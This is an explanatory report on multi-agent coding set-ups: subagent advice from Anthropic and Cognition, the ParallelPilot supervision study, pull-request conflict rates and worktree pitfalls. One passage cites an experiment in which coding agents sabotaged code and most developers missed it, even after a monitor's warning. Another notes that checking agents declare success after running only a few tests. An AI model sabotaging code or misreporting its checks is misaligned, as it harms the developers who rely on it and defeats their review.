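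The guide also suggests that handing over a subtask helps most when the subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens of text and the main agent needs little of it. It recommends leaving components that need constant back-and-forth to one agent.

Anthropic makes an exception for an agent that only checks finished work. It needs the program and a list of criteria, but not the reasons behind the code. Its most common failure is to declare success after running one or two tests and seeing them pass. Anthropic therefore advises developers to tell it explicitly to run the complete test suite.

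Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised some companies to remove subagents they already had. Many had built one agent to route requests, another to plan, and a specialist for each subject. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent with "skills" (instructions and tools it loads only when needed) frequently gave better results than subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company used about a dozen specialist agents for customer service and struggled to keep their tone consistent. Anthropic suspects that such designs often copy the company's organisation chart, because each department builds its own subagent.

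These examples are business assistants, which don't have to merge code. But the advice matches the results of the equal-budget experiments, in which teams rarely improved on a single agent that already did well. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work and checking, which is consistent with the 1,000-agent proof it published a month later.

### Cognition's case against teams

In June 2025, Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan published the post "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the post's two principles. The first is to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages" (a trace is the record of what an agent has read, written and done). The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

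Yan gives the example of two subagents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. One builds the background and the other builds the bird. Each has to make choices that its instructions leave open, such as the drawing style, and neither reports them because nobody asked. As a result, the two parts may not fit together.

*Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, explains that a subagent that receives only a short message about its subtask has no record of what other agents decided earlier. Copying the original request to every subagent doesn't solve this, because the request doesn't contain those decisions. Even the orchestrator's full trace would lack the choices two subagents are making at that moment. Yan therefore preferred a single agent that works through the task in order. In an interview a few months later, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does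 not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he discussed how information gets lost when agents pass it along.

CooperBench later found failures of this kind. In the Jinja2 example, the two agents agreed on which lines to edit but ended up with the wrong default value. However, if agents share full traces, each has to read everything the others have read, and the team loses the benefit of separate context windows. Sharing full traces is also unnecessary for decisions that affect only one module. In the Fermat project, for example, an agent could use a theorem without knowing any of the choices made in its proof.

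LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* compares Yan's post with Anthropic's account of its research system. The two appeared at about the same time and seemed to give opposite advice. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, points out that running agents in parallel is easier when they mainly read than when they write.

### What Cognition changed

In April 2026, Cognition announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. gu-log's *multi-agent* describes three of them:

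- A reviewing agent reads new code with a clean context, without the history of the agent that wrote it.
- A working agent consults another leading model for advice.
- A manager agent divides a large task among other Devin agents and collects the results.

Yan's new rule keeps writing "single-threaded", meaning that only one agent makes changes while the others contribute information and judgement. This keeps the second principle of 2025, because agents that don't write can't put conflicting decisions into the code. It partly abandons the first principle, since the reviewer deliberately doesn't see the writing agent's trace. That may help the reviewer notice mistakes that the writing agent had justified in its reasoning.

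Manager-led teams are harder to reconcile with the rule. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that these teams handle week-long tasks that produce several pull requests, so more than one agent must be writing. Presumably the rule applies to each part of the job separately. ZenML also reports that training models to communicate and delegate remains difficult.

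According to ZenML, Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and 58 percent of them are severe. The review seems useful, but the agent that wrote the code might have found some of the same bugs if Cognition had told it to check its own work in a fresh session.

Cognition has since launched a product that manages teams of Devin agents for days or weeks, as Shao (2026) describes in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*. Given an iPhone app, for example, it can divide up the work of building an Android version and keep that version up to date. Cognition's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in September 2026, so the company now has a large financial interest in the kind of system that Yan once advised against. Models have also improved since 2025, and it is hard to tell from the outside how much each of these reasons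 contributed to Cognition's shift.

### How many agents people run

The software consultant Patrick McKenzie writes in *Multiagent coding is the future* (Kalzumeus Software, 2026) that he used to run two or three agents by hand, about as many as he could sensibly manage. He now uses Grimm, an orchestrator that runs anywhere from two to more than a hundred Claude agents. The hedge fund Situational Awareness built it for its own staff. McKenzie has stopped writing code himself and compares his work to managing employees. He discloses that the fund is his client and has a large stake in Anthropic.

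*250,000 Lines of Code/Week* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that Anush Elangovan, a vice president at the chipmaker AMD, runs 10 to 12 Claude Code agents at once and uses 6.5 billion tokens a week. If the line count in the title is accurate, he uses 26,000 tokens per line, compared with about 21,000 for Anthropic's compiler.

Four agents can be too many for a job that doesn't divide well. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had four subagents restructuring one part of a program when their results began to arrive out of order. In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), he concludes that an orchestrator should use subagents mainly to keep its own context window free, and should have explicit rules for when to delegate. He calls this conclusion exploratory because it rests on one incident.

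Accounts like these show what people, or their employers, find worth paying for, but they are poor evidence of the best team size. A developer who is happy with twelve agents hasn't learned how six or thirty would have done on the same work, and people who tried a dozen agents and gave up are less likely to describe the experience on a podcast.

### Five practices for supervising agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied smaller and more typical set-ups. They first interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. The most they had run at once was usually between three and eight, although one person had sent small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. The interviewees had mostly started using several agents to fill the time they spent waiting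 for one.

All 14 described extra work in coordinating and watching the agents. One compared it to being a quarterback, and another could no longer remember what they had told each agent to do. Long and colleagues grouped the ways in which the developers coped into five practices, abbreviated as PILOT:

| Practice | Purpose | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose tasks that can run at the same time and prepare the instructions | Nine wrote instructions they could reuse |
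| Isolating | Keep agents from interfering with each other | Eleven divided the code or tasks into separate parts |
| Logging | Record what each agent did and why | Seven kept text files of decisions and results |
| Observing | See what every agent is doing | Ten arranged their screens so that every session was a glance away |
| Triaging | Decide which agent needs attention first | Many watched for activity indicators to stop |

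The practices often failed. Developers regularly discovered that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question they hadn't noticed. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work from several agents took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

### A test with sixteen developers

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a program that runs alongside ordinary coding agents. It works out which tasks depend on each other or change the same files, and suggests an order for doing them. It also summarises what each agent has done and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

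Sixteen other Microsoft employees each worked on two small projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without. Each project had six tickets, or small programming tasks, and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets required changes to the same file, one depended on another, and two were independent. Participants varied in whether they used ParallelPilot first or second, and in which project they used it for.

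| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Time spent | 16.3 min | 13.8 min |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would feel comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The study's headline gain of 63 percent is in tickets completed per minute. The number of completed tickets rose by 36 percent, though it couldn't have risen much further, because 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot.

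The test doesn't show that the additional agent caused the gain. Participants also received a plan, a dashboard, and a short video about the five practices, and 15 of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel agents. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to divide the work.

Participants did not feel significantly more in control of the agents, or more successful at redirecting them. The dashboard showed when an agent needed help, but participants still had to understand what the agent had done before they could give useful help. The test also left out reviewing code, handling pull requests and merging, so it provides little evidence about the part of the job where more agents create the most work for a person.

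### One reviewer for many agents

A person who supervises agents is a shared resource, much like the locked file that held up Cursor's first team. Suppose that an agent works alone for w minutes and then waits while the person spends r minutes answering its questions and reviewing its code. One person can keep at most

(w + r) / r

agents busy. If agents work for 20 minutes and then need five, the limit is (20 + 5)/5 = 5 agents. These times are invented, but the formula shows why longer tasks may not help. If agents work four times as long and produce four times as much code to review, the limit is (80 + 20)/20, which is still five.

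Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even at 40 lines a minute, reviewing all of Elangovan's 250,000 lines a week would take about 104 hours. Anyone working at this scale has to leave most of the checking to tests or other agents.

At OpenAI, agents wrote all the code for ChatGPT's advertising product. In InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer Brian Yang described several layers of testing, isolated environments for the agents, and pull requests that people review in batches. The large projects also relied on automatic checks.

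People who review an agent's work can still miss serious problems. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents and 94 percent failed to detect an agent's sabotage. When a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed it. Adding agents leaves a reviewer less time for each change, which may make such mistakes more common.

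### Conflicts among pull requests

Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 GitHub repositories and found that 79.4 percent were open at the same time as another one in the same repository. In nearly all of these overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product. They also replayed merges, and in 26.8 percent of the resulting conflict reports, one side had changed a file that the other had deleted.

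A reviewer with several open pull requests may face many conflicts, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of pull requests. If 19.8 percent of pairs conflict, the rate for pairs from the same product, six open pull requests would have about three conflicts among their 15 pairs, and twelve would have about 13 among their 66. The rate varies between repositories, and merging changes promptly keeps the number of open pull requests down.

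The 27.67 percent conflict rate in *AgenticFlict* needs correction before it is used as a general figure. *AgenticFlict* excludes pull requests that developers had already merged, and a conflict is one reason a pull request stays unmerged. The conflicts it found amount to about 3 percent of the 932,791 pull requests in the original collection. The true rate is probably higher than 3 percent, since developers may have resolved some conflicts before merging.

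Larger changes conflicted much more often. Pull requests that changed about 2 lines conflicted 9.9 percent of the time, and those that changed about 25 lines conflicted nearly 30 percent of the time. McKenzie tells his agents to combine quick fixes every few hours because many small pull requests take effort to process, but a combined pull request is larger and stays on its branch longer, so it is more likely to conflict.

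### What separate working copies don't prevent

Many developers give each agent its own worktree so that agents can't overwrite each other's files. The agents can still make incompatible changes, and UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* list the belief that worktrees prevent this as a common misunderstanding.

Suppose that the web shop stores its discount codes in a database table. One agent renames a column to make its meaning clearer, while another writes a report on how often customers use each code:

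```sql
-- Agent A's worktree: migrations/rename_code.sql
ALTER TABLE discounts RENAME COLUMN code TO coupon_code;

-- Agent B's worktree: reports/usage.sql
SELECT code, COUNT(*) FROM orders_with_discounts
JOIN discounts USING (discount_id)
GROUP BY code;
```

The agents have changed different files, so Git merges their work without a conflict. If each agent has its own test database, both sets of tests pass before the merge. Afterwards, the report fails because the column `code` no longer exists.

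If the agents share one test database, problems start earlier. When agent A renames the column, agent B's tests fail, even though no file in agent B's worktree has changed. Agent B may decide that the database is faulty and change the name back, which breaks agent A's work. Hall (2026) warns in *AI agent collisions* that agents can use tokens repeatedly "fixing" each other's changes in this way.

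Hall recommends separate databases where possible and a single owner for each shared interface or database structure. Agents that depend on a shared interface or structure should start after its owner has settled it, or test against an agreed description. If several agents would have to change the same sensitive code, Hall suggests that one agent write while the others investigate and criticise, which is close to Cognition's rule. Hall also advises developers to count review and rework as well as tokens, and to run fewer agents if adding one makes the queue of conflicting changes longer.
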